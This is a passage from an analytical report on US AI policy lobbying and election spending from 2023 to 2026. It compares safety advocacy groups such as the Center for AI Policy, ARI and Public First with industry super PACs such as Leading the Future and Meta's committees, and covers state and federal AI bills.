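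The argument works for research that can only have influence through lobbyists, but much of the research had other routes. RAND's researchers gave draft text directly to the White House in 2023, and AI companies can adopt a safety practice after reading about it. Research can also change which law advocates should ask for, which matters a lot to a funder who fears backing the wrong one. The case for hiring more advocates is strongest for Congress, where researchers had little power to win votes.

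For the second estimate, Green-Lowe's former colleague found that less than 2 percent of publicly listed AI safety grants went to direct advocacy, the kind that 501(c)(4) groups do. Allowing for private gifts, he was 90 percent confident that the true share lay between 1 and 15 percent, and a person familiar with the field gave 2.5 percent as a best guess. That would be $20 million a year, based on his estimate of about $800 million in total yearly spending on AI safety.

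This figure is very uncertain. He thought the total could be anywhere from $400 million to $2 billion, so advocacy could have received between $4 million and $300 million. His central total is four times Open Philanthropy's 2024 upper estimate for philanthropy in the field. He may have included safety work that companies pay for themselves, in which case advocacy would be a larger share of what philanthropists gave. Direct advocacy probably received a small part of the money in 2025, but "under 3 percent" is too precise.

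### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy is the best test of what a small, outspoken lobbying group could do and how funders would treat it. Four volunteers with no political experience started it in June 2023. It made its first professional hires that winter, and much of the original team then left. It reached its full size of ten only in January 2025.

The centre asked Congress for more than most other groups did. It published a model bill in April 2024 and revised it a year later into a scheme of compulsory private audits for the most advanced AI systems. A small government office would check the audits and could block a system's release. The bill also covered liability, the tracking of large data centres and emergency powers to stop an AI system that was causing a catastrophe. The centre did not ask for a ban or a pause because, in its experience, congressional staff met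 that idea with blank stares and soon ended the meeting.

The centre held 406 meetings with congressional offices in under two years, or about 50 a quarter. That is a good number for a group that averaged six full-time staff, though its two lobbyists in 2025 had 535 members of Congress and some 250 committees and subcommittees to cover. Green-Lowe reports that three offices accepted the centre's changes to draft bills, such as wider powers for a safety office and more financial independence for safety officials. None of the three bills passed. He did not name the offices because that would have broken their trust, so outsiders cannot confirm the edits or judge how much they mattered.

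Other results are easier to check. Three congressional offices quoted the centre in press releases, and it was the only organisation listed as endorsing the Nucleic Acid Screening Act, a bill to help laboratories vet customers who order synthetic DNA. It also tried a small version of the plan Bradley Tusk had proposed in 2023, sending congressional candidates a questionnaire and endorsing two who promised to promote AI safety. One of them, Representative Tom Kean Jr. of New Jersey, later sent the heads of AI companies a pointed letter about their voluntary security commitments, in language that partly echoed the questionnaire. This was a modest result, but the effort cost very little compared with the Flynn campaign.

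In 2024 several donors wrote the centre six-figure cheques after a half-hour video call. The following year its income fell by more than half. Green-Lowe applied without success to Open Philanthropy, Longview, the Long-Term Future Fund and at least five other funders or donors. Some said that they had better options or no longer thought politics was an effective way to make AI safer, and others had heard from third parties that the centre was not a good use of money. None gave him a specific criticism of its work. In May 2025 he announced that the centre had about $150,000 left and costs of $133,000 a month. It closed later that year.

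The centre had made mistakes. His former colleague says that it hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them and lacked technical expertise. Its staff disagreed about strategy, and two founders left early. He first blamed the funders' dislike of advocacy, but several people who knew the funding world told him that the centre's own problems mattered more, and he partly came to agree. One potential donor said that when every major funder has declined to support a group, there is usually a reason, and that funders have little incentive to state it in public.

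The centre's closure is therefore weak evidence that funders rejected lobbying in general. Some of them had supported it a year earlier, and Open Philanthropy was by then funding Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had a larger staff, more conventional political experience and a broader agenda that included present harms. Funders had become willing to pay for that kind of advocacy. After the centre closed, its former employee knew of no other advocacy group still drafting a comprehensive law against catastrophic AI risks.

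## What did the AI industry build in 2024 and 2025?

At the end of 2023 the largest technology companies had experienced lobbyists in Washington, but neither they nor the safety advocates had a notable super PAC devoted to AI. The industry's lobbying grew over the next two years, mostly by adding to existing operations, but its election committees were new. In August 2025 a small group of investors and executives launched a network of super PACs called Leading the Future, and by the end of the year four people had given it $50 million.

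### Lobbying totals since 2024

Most of the 2025 figures below come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, an analysis by Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics. The approximate 2024 totals for Meta and OpenAI are calculated from the growth rates in that analysis. Anthropic's 2025 total comes from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), and the figures for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz come from The American Bazaar. The last column is the sum of three quarterly reports for each company.

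| Company | 2024 | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | About $24.3 million | $26.29 million | About $19 million |
| Nvidia | $640,000 | $4.95 million | About $4.7 million |
| Anthropic | Unclear | $3.1 million | About $5.6 million |
| OpenAI | About $1.8 million | $2.99 million | About $3.75 million |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $1.8 million | $1.49 million by August | Unclear |

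The AI companies' lobbying budgets grew quickly from a low base. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.56 million, up from $360,000 a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1.02 million, up from $560,000 (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's spending rose to $1.97 million in the second quarter (Issue One, *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day*, 2026) and $2.11 million in the third.

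In 2025, Meta spent more than twice as much on lobbying as Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI combined. It spent slightly less in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025. Its quarterly spending fell from $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to the advocacy group Tech Oversight, to $5.9 million in the third, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026).

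Nvidia's sudden growth in lobbying was mainly about selling chips to China and had little to do with AI safety laws. The federal government had blocked it from selling its most advanced chips there, which cost it an estimated $50 billion in sales, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. The $4.95 million it spent on lobbying was small by comparison. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump several times in 2025, and Trump relaxed the ban that July and lifted it in December. Huang's access to the president may have mattered more than the lobbyists did.

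Watchdog groups' lobbying totals do not always match the companies' filings. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million between them in the third quarter of 2026. The companies' own reports add up to $5.79 million, as Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) points out. Infobae attributes the difference to the different accounting methods that the law allows. Those methods make the companies hard to compare, but they don't explain why POGO's total is higher than the sum of the three reported figures. POGO may have double-counted payments to outside lobbying firms. Double-counting could also explain why Infobae puts Nvidia's 2025 spending at $6 million, about $1 million above Issue One's figure.

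POGO found that the three companies spent 61 percent more than in the third quarter of 2025. The companies' own reports suggest a similar increase, of about 50 percent.

### What the AI lobbying counts include

Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026). They earned a record $37.2 million of that in the last quarter, 38 percent more than a year earlier. The figures come from Bloomberg Government, a sister service, whose *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* reported almost $92 million for the first three quarters and explained how it was counted. The full-year total was probably counted the same way, since it matches that figure plus the last quarter.

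Bloomberg Government searched the reports of outside lobbying firms for a long list of words, including "LLM", "robotics" and "internet of things", and counted all the income on any report that contained one of them. It left out companies' reports on their in-house lobbying. The $130 million therefore includes some money for work on taxes or trade, and excludes most of what a company like Meta spends on lobbying. The figure shows that demand for outside AI lobbyists was rising, but it doesn't measure how much the AI industry spent.

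Some of the clients wanted stricter rules for AI companies. One small firm in the analysis represents the Association of American Publishers and Walt Disney. Publishers and film studios often oppose AI developers over copyright. Another firm represents the Center for Humane Technology, a frequent critic of the technology industry. Spending counted as "AI lobbying" may therefore come from either side of a dispute.

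Public Citizen, the consumer group that had counted AI lobbyists in 2023, also counted them for 2025. Its report *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026) found that 3,570 of the 13,699 federal lobbyists active that year, or 26 percent, had worked on AI issues. The count included anyone who had mentioned artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centres in at least one lobbying report that year, however small a part of their work it was. Nine in ten of them had mentioned AI by name.

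| Year | Lobbyists who reported AI issues | Share of all federal lobbyists |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% |
| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% |

The number of AI lobbyists grew fastest in 2023, by 66 percent, and grew by only 15 percent in 2025. Moore (2026), in *AI Boom on K Street*, also writes that the number of lobbyists rose to 6,110, but that figure is Public Citizen's count of lobbyist-client pairs.

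Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82 percent of those pairs. The corporate share was already 85 percent in 2023, according to Public Citizen's earlier study. The two studies used slightly different search terms, so the small fall may not reflect a real change, but there is no sign that the corporate share grew.

### Anthropic's place in the industry totals

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". POGO's totals include Anthropic, which supports legal rules for the most powerful AI systems. Anthropic's filing accounted for more than a third of what the three companies reported in the third quarter of 2026. POGO also notes that some companies favour more oversight.

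Issue One found that 11 large technology companies and their trade associations spent $41.8 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, about $3.7 million more than a year earlier. Anthropic's spending rose by about $2.3 million over the same period, more than half of the net increase, so the larger total is not evidence of growing opposition to regulation.

Not all of Anthropic's lobbying was in support of AI safety. Axios reported that in the second quarter the company lobbied on export controls and safety standards, but also on military procurement, energy research funding and AI in health care. Anthropic also had to negotiate with the administration on its own behalf after the Commerce Department imposed export controls on it in June 2026 that took its models offline. No filing shows how much it spent on each subject.

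### Access to the White House

Lobbying reports omit much of the influence that technology executives gained under Trump, just as the 2023 reports omitted safety advocates' contacts in the Biden administration. Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $12 million to Trump's super PAC, MAGA Inc., and in March 2026 Trump named Andreessen to his science and technology advisory council, according to Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor*. The firm also helped shape the executive order Trump signed in December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Revolving Door Project.

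The December order addressed a complaint shared by Meta, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz that companies would struggle to comply with a different AI law in each state. But a later president could revoke the order, as Trump had revoked Biden's. Only Congress could override state laws durably, so the industry needed votes there.

Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* suggests that super PACs, and gifts to projects such as Trump's White House ballroom, might achieve more than lobbying while the White House dictates AI policy. That argument is stronger for the gifts than for the super PACs, because a super PAC that spends on House and Senate races mainly affects Congress and is therefore most useful to an industry that wants a law passed.

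### The crypto industry's model

The AI industry copied its method from cryptocurrency companies, whose super PAC, Fairshake, became one of the largest spenders in the 2024 congressional elections. Fairshake's money came from a few sources, mainly the exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz, which contributed $47.5 million according to Engadget.

Fairshake spent in both parties through two affiliated super PACs, Protect Progress for Democrats and Defend American Jobs for Republicans. A Democrat could therefore accept help from a committee that supported only Democrats, even though the same donors backed Republicans elsewhere. The industry would have allies in Congress whichever party won, whereas Sam Bankman-Fried's committee had supported only Democrats in 2022.

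Few voters choose a senator because of cryptocurrency, so most of Fairshake's advertisements used other subjects that might sway them. In early 2024 it spent about $10 million attacking Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman running for the Senate in California, with messages about her campaign donors. Later that year its Republican affiliate spent about $40 million to help Bernie Moreno defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who chaired the banking committee and was sceptical of cryptocurrency. Other politicians could still see who had paid for the advertisements and why.

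This is also why a large reserve is useful. If an effective attack costs $10 million, a super PAC with $100 million can afford only ten. But if 50 members of Congress each think they could be among the ten targets, all 50 have a reason to avoid provoking the super PAC, and it may never have to spend most of the money. Fairshake kept more than $100 million for the next elections and made sure people knew.

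Fairshake said that 53 of the 58 candidates it had supported won. This is limited evidence of its power, because a committee can raise its success rate by supporting people who are likely to win anyway. Porter was behind a better-funded Democrat before the attacks, and Trump won Ohio by about 11 points on the day Brown lost, so both might have lost anyway. Still, the risk that the money might decide the next race is enough to make a sitting member of Congress cautious.

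### How Leading the Future copied it

Andreessen Horowitz also helped found Leading the Future. One of its two leaders, Josh Vlasto, had been a spokesman for Fairshake and earlier worked for Chuck Schumer, the Democratic Senate leader. The other, Zac Moffatt, is a Republican strategist. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto’s Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) describes the network as drawing on the crypto industry's success in 2024. Its structure is almost the same as Fairshake's.

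| Organisation | Role | Raised in 2025 | Left on 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Main super PAC | $50.3 million | $39.3 million |
| Think Big | Super PAC for Democrats | $5.5 million | About $5.4 million |
| American Mission | Super PAC for Republicans | About $5.25 million | About $5 million |
| Build American AI | Non-profit advocacy group | Need not report to the FEC | Need not report to the FEC |

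The figures come from FEC filings that the news site NOTUS reported in January 2026. OpenAI president and co-founder Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, each gave the main committee $12.5 million, as did Andreessen and Horowitz. These four gifts make up all but about $300,000 of what the committee raised. The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000 to Think Big, and a company belonging to another investor, Joe Lonsdale, gave $250,000 to American Mission. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, also contributed.

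The Brockmans' $25 million was five times OpenAI's total spending on federal lobbying through the end of 2025. Within about five months of the launch, the four large donors together gave more than twice the $20 million that one advocate estimated all direct advocacy for AI safety received in 2025, though that estimate is very uncertain. People who have the money and can hire staff who have just run a super PAC can evidently build one quickly.

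### The $125 million and the $50.3 million

The network said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and entered 2026 with $70 million in cash. Its main super PAC reported receiving $50.3 million. The $125 million is larger because it covers every group in the network, including non-profits that do not report to the FEC.

The other super PACs account for little of the gap between the announced total and the filings. Think Big and American Mission each received $5 million from Leading the Future, money already counted in the $50.3 million. Only Conway's and Lonsdale's gifts add to that figure, bringing donations to the three super PACs to about $51 million, close to the $50.8 million in Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). About $74 million of the announced total does not appear in any of their filings.

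Build American AI may have received some of the money. It reports its total income to the IRS only once a year, and it can run advertisements that praise or criticise a candidate's record on AI as long as they avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat". Donors who wanted to stay anonymous had a good reason to give to it instead of the super PACs.

But much of the $74 million had probably been promised and not yet paid. The three super PACs held $49.6 million of the network's $70 million at the end of the year, which leaves about $20 million for the other groups. If donors had already paid the full $74 million, those groups would have had to spend about $54 million in a few months, which seems unlikely because the network had entered only two congressional races by January. Andreessen and Horowitz gave another $25 million in early 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz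 Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). This matched what they gave in 2025 and would fit with a $50 million pledge paid in two halves.

NOTUS reports that Leading the Future also gave $5 million to Build American AI, but this payment is hard to reconcile with the accounts. If Leading the Future gave $5 million to each of three groups, it should have had at most $35.3 million left, $4 million less than it reported. The third payment may have come after the end of the year.

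A group that relies on deterrence benefits from announcing the largest number it can defend. Later totals need the same caution. According to a July 2026 CNBC analysis, available as Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), the two largest AI political committees had raised more than $200 million, but this total also relies on the groups' own figures.

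### What Leading the Future wanted

Leading the Future said it would support candidates of both parties who were committed to a "national regulatory framework for AI". NOTUS calls the phrase a euphemism for stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws. The phrase alone does not show whether Congress would replace state laws with a strict national law or override them and add almost nothing. A safety advocate might accept the first, but the second would be worse than having no federal law.

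The network's choice of opponent is better evidence. In one of its first two races, a Democratic primary in New York, it opposed Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written one of the first state AI safety laws. In the other, it supported Chris Gober, a Texas Republican and lawyer for Elon Musk who promised to protect American innovation from Chinese espionage and invest in AI infrastructure. A group that wanted a strict national standard would have had little reason to oppose Bores. His law applied only to New York, but attacking him also warned legislators in other states who might want to copy it.

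Leading the Future's affiliates had spent more than $5.1 million on federal races by late February 2026, and most of their advertisements didn't mention AI, according to Moore. AI was a riskier subject for the network than cryptocurrency had been for Fairshake. Most voters had no strong opinion about cryptocurrency in 2024, but by 2026 many worried that AI would take jobs and raise electricity bills. An opponent of a candidate the network backed could make its donors an issue, as had happened to Carrick Flynn in Oregon. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who co-founded a rival network of super PACs, told NOTUS that the industry could not "co-opt a complacent public" on AI. Carson had an interest in saying so because he was raising money to oppose Leading the Future, but the contrast with cryptocurrency is fair.

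### Meta's own committees

Meta built its own super PACs for state elections instead of relying on Leading the Future. It announced a committee for California in August 2025, and the next month it started the American Technology Excellence Project to work in other states. By February 2026, Meta's planned spending had reached $65 million, about two and a half times what it spent on federal lobbying in 2025.

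States, rather than Congress, were passing AI laws. State legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI measures in 2025, and California and New York both enacted transparency requirements for developers of large AI models. Congress twice declined that year to limit state AI laws. Leading the Future sought a federal law that would make many of the state measures irrelevant, but if that effort failed, Meta would still want friendly legislators in the states.

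Money also goes further in state legislative races. Spending $500,000 on one race would be a very large sum in most districts, and $65 million could pay for 130 campaigns of that size. A congressional candidate can often raise enough to answer an attack, but a state legislator with a small budget and little press coverage may have no way to respond.

Meta had interests that the other AI companies did not fully share. Legislators of both parties had criticised it for years over children's safety on Facebook and Instagram, and it lobbied Congress on the subject throughout 2025 and 2026. With its own super PACs, Meta could choose candidates for their views on social media as well as AI, but it gave up some secrecy because the super PACs have to name it as a donor.

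## How did safety advocates build lobbying groups and super PACs after 2023?

Safety advocates started several lobbying groups within a few months of the extinction statement of May 2023, but they had no sizeable super PAC until late 2025. Between those dates, they ran their first big campaign, for a state law in California.

### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published the outline of an AI safety bill in September 2023 and introduced the full version, SB 1047, the following February. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, and take reasonable care to prevent harms such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. The state attorney general could have sued developers who broke the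 rules.

In California an outside group can sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to write it and lobbying for it. SB 1047 had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, and the California branch of the Economic Security Project, which campaigns on incomes and corporate power. The Action Fund had only two employees in 2023, so advocates could evidently get a serious bill before a legislature without a large organisation, provided they had a willing author. Wiener was already interested.

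OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, the start-up investor Y Combinator and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. They argued that it would drive AI companies out of the state and discourage developers from releasing models for anyone to modify. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several, and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill.

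The California Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May 2024, and the Assembly passed it by 48 to 16 in August. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones used in risky settings could be just as dangerous. That is a substantive policy objection, and outsiders can't tell how much the lobbying influenced him. But once the companies had failed to stop the bill in the legislature, they had to persuade only Newsom, and the safety groups had no election money to reward or punish him.

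In 2025 Wiener introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, which required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Encode (formerly Encode Justice) and the Economic Security Project's California branch, which had both sponsored the earlier bill, sponsored this one with a new group called the Secure AI Project. Newsom signed it that September, exactly a year after the veto and 28 months after the extinction statement, though it was weaker than the law the advocates had wanted.

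### Larger groups in Washington

The biggest change in Washington was the growth of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which Eric Gastfriend founded with Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman and under secretary of the Army. Open Philanthropy later supported it. By the summer of 2026, Leicht could call ARI "the premier safety advocacy group" in *The Flood*. It was holding press conferences with union leaders and law professors, organising state legislators against a bill in Congress, and buying advertisements against a sitting member of the House, a combination no safety group could have managed in 2023.

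The AI Policy Network, a newer advocacy group, focuses on preparing the government for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Mark Beall, its head of government affairs, had worked on AI policy at the Pentagon and testified to the House committee on competition with China in June 2025. The Secure AI Project and Encode did much of their work in state capitals. Federal lobbying reports don't cover that work, so counting only federal registrations would underestimate the safety lobby.

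These groups partly replaced the Center for AI Policy, which closed in 2025. The center had drafted one comprehensive law and asked Congress to pass it, whereas ARI and Encode spent much of 2025 and 2026 defending states' right to pass their own laws.

### The vote on the state-law moratorium

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending package. Senate Republicans tried to keep a version of the ban by tying it to federal money for broadband. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban.

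The margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had agreed to a compromise with Ted Cruz that would have shortened the ban to five years and made exceptions for child safety and for performers' voices and likenesses. She dropped the deal after critics told her the exceptions were too weak, and proposed removing the ban. Without her support, the ban probably lacked the votes to survive, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. The outcome had depended on a handful of Republican senators, and it was settled before most of the 99 votes were cast.

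The coalition against the moratorium included ARI and Encode, state attorneys general and legislators from both parties, Republican governors, child safety groups, trade unions, musicians, and populist conservatives such as Steve Bannon. Leicht describes it as "almost impossibly broad". Few of its members were mainly concerned with catastrophic risk. Blackburn was more concerned about children and Nashville's musicians, whom a Tennessee law protects from AI imitation.

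Safety groups can therefore claim some credit for helping to organise the campaign, but probably not for the result. Governors and attorneys general would have objected to losing their powers anyway, and they already had access to their own senators. In late 2025 Congress also dropped a similar measure from the yearly defence bill. Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a letter from a group of advocacy organisations, attributes that defeat to state legislators, attorneys general and the public. The letter was meant to sway Congress, so the organisations had reason to emphasise public anger rather than lobbying, but their explanation fits what happened in July.

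Stopping a bill is also easier than passing one, because a determined opponent gets several chances to block or weaken it, as NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* points out. The coalition was well suited to blocking bills because its members only had to agree on what they opposed.

### Public First and its super PACs

Carson and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, announced Public First in November 2025, about three months after the industry's network, Leading the Future, launched. Both networks have separate super PACs for each party, but Public First's central organisation is a 501(c)(4) group, Public First Action, whereas Leading the Future's is a super PAC. The cash figures below come from Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*.

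| Organisation | Role | Cash at the end of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | 501(c)(4) group that funds the rest | Not in the FEC filings |
| Public First PAC | Super PAC for both parties | About $494,000 |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | Super PAC for Democrats | About $1.3 million |
| Defending Our Values PAC | Super PAC for Republicans | Nearly $315,000 |

The three super PACs had about $2.1 million between them, compared with $31.5 million at Leading the Future's main committee. Axios concluded that the safety groups were far behind, which was probably too pessimistic, because Public First Action could hold its money and pass it to the super PACs when they needed it. Their bank balances were therefore a poor measure of what the network could spend. Public First Action announced on 30 June that it had raised more than $80 million, $20 million of it in the previous ten days,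 according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its organisers credited a backlash against the industry's spending. The $80 million is the group's own figure, as Leading the Future's $125 million was, and outsiders cannot check most of it.

The network worked hard to court Republicans. One of the first candidates it backed was Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee (Reuters, *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation*, 2026). In July 2026 it began a $15 million project to win conservative support for AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, 2026). Some funders had worried that campaigning would turn AI safety into one party's cause, and working with both parties reduced that risk.

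### Anthropic's gifts

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. In its announcement, the company said that "vast resources" had gone to political organisations opposed to AI safeguards and that there were few organised efforts on the other side (Anthropic, 2026). It gave another $20 million on 21 July.

Reuters described Anthropic's February gift as money to back candidates. Anthropic's first announcement did not rule this out, but in its second, in July, Anthropic (2026) wrote that neither of its gifts can be used to influence an election for federal, state or local office, and that both were for public education and policy work.

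Despite the restriction, the gifts still have some indirect effect on elections. A 501(c)(4) group may not make campaigning its primary activity, which many lawyers take to mean that campaigning must be less than half of its spending. If Public First Action spends Anthropic's $40 million on education, it can spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections and stay below half. Without Anthropic's money, those donors would have to give almost $80 million to pay for the same campaigning, because they would have to fund the education as well. This is legal and consistent with Anthropic's terms.

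Anthropic had provided at most 40 percent of the network's money after its second gift, not half as Scripps News reported. The $80 million total that Scripps cited dates from June, when Anthropic had given only $20 million, or a quarter. The second gift must have brought the total to at least $100 million.

Anthropic executives and employees also gave as individuals, contributing much of the roughly $3.4 million that Public First PAC raised in the second quarter of 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, gave $1 million. These gifts went directly to a super PAC and could pay for campaign advertisements.

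### Guardrails Alliance

Democratic organisers Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix launched a second safety super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, on 18 June 2026. Its money comes from technology workers, unions and parents. According to Constantin's *Guardrails Alliance* (2026), the group had about $5 million available and hoped to raise $15 million before the election. But its filing showed less than $400,000 in cash at the end of June. It may have spent some of the $5 million on a New York primary that month, or the figure may have included unpaid pledges.

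Guardrails Alliance also has broader aims than preventing catastrophe. It campaigns for workers' rights and against the political power of AI billionaires, and many of its supporters would not call themselves AI safety advocates. It gained influence by organising people inside the companies. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that Greg Brockman of OpenAI had withdrawn a $25 million donation to Leading the Future after pressure from technology workers. The donation was about 20 times the $1.2 million that Guardrails Alliance then planned to spend on its first general-election advertisements.

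The same day, a group called Guardrails Action warned candidates that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety rules (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Bradley Tusk had recommended almost exactly this 40 months earlier, in 2023. By the time of the warning, another new Democratic group, Tomorrow Together, was also campaigning for limits on AI and data centres. It spent $6.5 million on the midterms (Riccardi, *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*).

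### How long it took

The intervals in the table start on 30 May 2023, the date of the extinction statement. If attention peaked instead with Biden's executive order on 30 October, each interval is five months shorter.

| New body or event | Date | Months after the statement |
|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Forming by October 2023 | About 5 |
| AI Policy Network and Secure AI Project | Active by mid-2025 | 25 at most |
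| Leading the Future (industry) | August 2025 | 27 |
| Public First | November 2025 | 30 |
| Anthropic's first gift | February 2026 | 32 |
| Guardrails Alliance | June 2026 | 37 |

The safety side built its election network two and a half years after it had received the most attention, but only about three months after the industry built one. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at Berkeley who gave $500,000 to Public First's super PACs, said the industry's super PAC had motivated him in particular. The advocates could have started earlier, because super PACs had been legal since 2010, but some of their donors seem to have needed an opponent before they would give.

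### Undisclosed donors

Public First Action does not name its donors, although its policy agenda begins with "Accountability and Transparency" for AI companies. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised the group for this in 2026, noting that it had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs. Because of the restriction on Anthropic's gift, none of that money could have come from Anthropic, so it must have come from donors the public could not identify.

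Jobs and Democracy PAC then received nearly $10 million from Public First Action in the second quarter of 2026, compared with $3.3 million from Public First PAC, which does name its donors. Together with the earlier $5.5 million, the Public First Action money brought the total from unnamed donors to about $15 million by the end of June. This is awkward for a movement that values openness, because Leading the Future, on the other side, names the people who fund its super PACs. Leading the Future also has a non-profit that keeps its donors secret, but the non-profit is not its main way of influencing elections.

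Public First Action declined to discuss its donors. Cohen, who gave openly, told Transformer that using a 501(c)(4) group in this way "seems pretty standard", and Transformer agrees that it is common. Transformer also concedes that secrecy about a dangerous AI model could do much more harm than secrecy about a campaign gift. Carson said the donors included employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X, according to a CNBC article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. Those employees may have had a good reason to stay anonymous, since they might not want their managers to know. But employees of Google and OpenAI also gave to Public First PAC under their own names, so fear of an employer can't explain all the secrecy.

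The critics are right that voters should be able to find out who pays for an advertisement. "Everyone does it" is a weak defence for a group that asks AI companies to do more than the law requires. Nobody has shown that the unnamed donors wanted anything other than AI safety laws, but people outside the group can't check.

### Dependence on one company

Some campaign reformers see Public First as part of the AI industry's political spending rather than as an opponent of the industry. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic among the companies and executives that together gave more than $180 million to "industry-affiliated" political groups before the midterms. On this view, two factions of AI donors were fighting over which rules would suit them.

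Public First and Anthropic have similar aims. In February Public First's priorities were more openness from AI companies, no override of state laws without a strong federal standard, export controls on chips, and rules for the most serious risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026). Anthropic's announcement listed the same four. Export controls would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. This overlap doesn't show that Anthropic set the agenda, since donors look for groups they already agree with, and many safety researchers with no stake in the company support the same policies.

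Anthropic replies that good rules would mean "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It wants the transparency rules to apply only to developers of the most powerful models, including itself. In July it went further and said governments should be able to slow or block the release of dangerous models. Public First had raised three quarters of its money from donors other than Anthropic by the end of June.

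These are reasonable answers, but they leave open how Public First would act if its interests conflicted with Anthropic's. If Congress considered a temporary halt to training the most powerful models and Anthropic opposed it, Public First's leaders would have to decide whether to campaign against the wishes of a donor that had given them $40 million. They are not known to have faced such a choice.

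McHugh reports in *Leading AI safety advocate likely to run for president* that Politico's polling found Americans do not notably distinguish Anthropic from other AI companies. A candidate who accepts Public First's help to look independent of Big Tech may therefore find that voters see only another AI company's money. Leicht thinks the cause is a shortage of organisations. He writes that when Anthropic decided to spend on politics, only a few 501(c)(4) groups had credible political operatives in charge, so the money went to one of them and made it even larger.

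### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. They were seeking comments and had not yet formally introduced it, according to *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026). The draft offered the safety movement a trade. States would lose the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years, while the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's small AI testing office, would be written into law and receive $100 million, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Large developers would have to keep the government informed about their most advanced models and plan for the worst cyber risks, according to Gizmodo's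 *New Bipartisan Legislation Takes a Big Step Forward*.

The sponsors argued in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that Congress should build a clear national framework. *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action.

ARI and other prominent safety groups rejected the draft. ARI joined Encode, Public Citizen and others in collecting thousands of signatures from voters in Trahan's home state, and it bought advertisements against her. Leicht, who liked the draft, complains that the advertisements ignored its safety measures and linked the override of state laws to murders and school shootings. One ended with pictures of a candlelight vigil for dead children. He fears that the campaign against Trahan will discourage other politicians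 from trying to compromise on AI safety.

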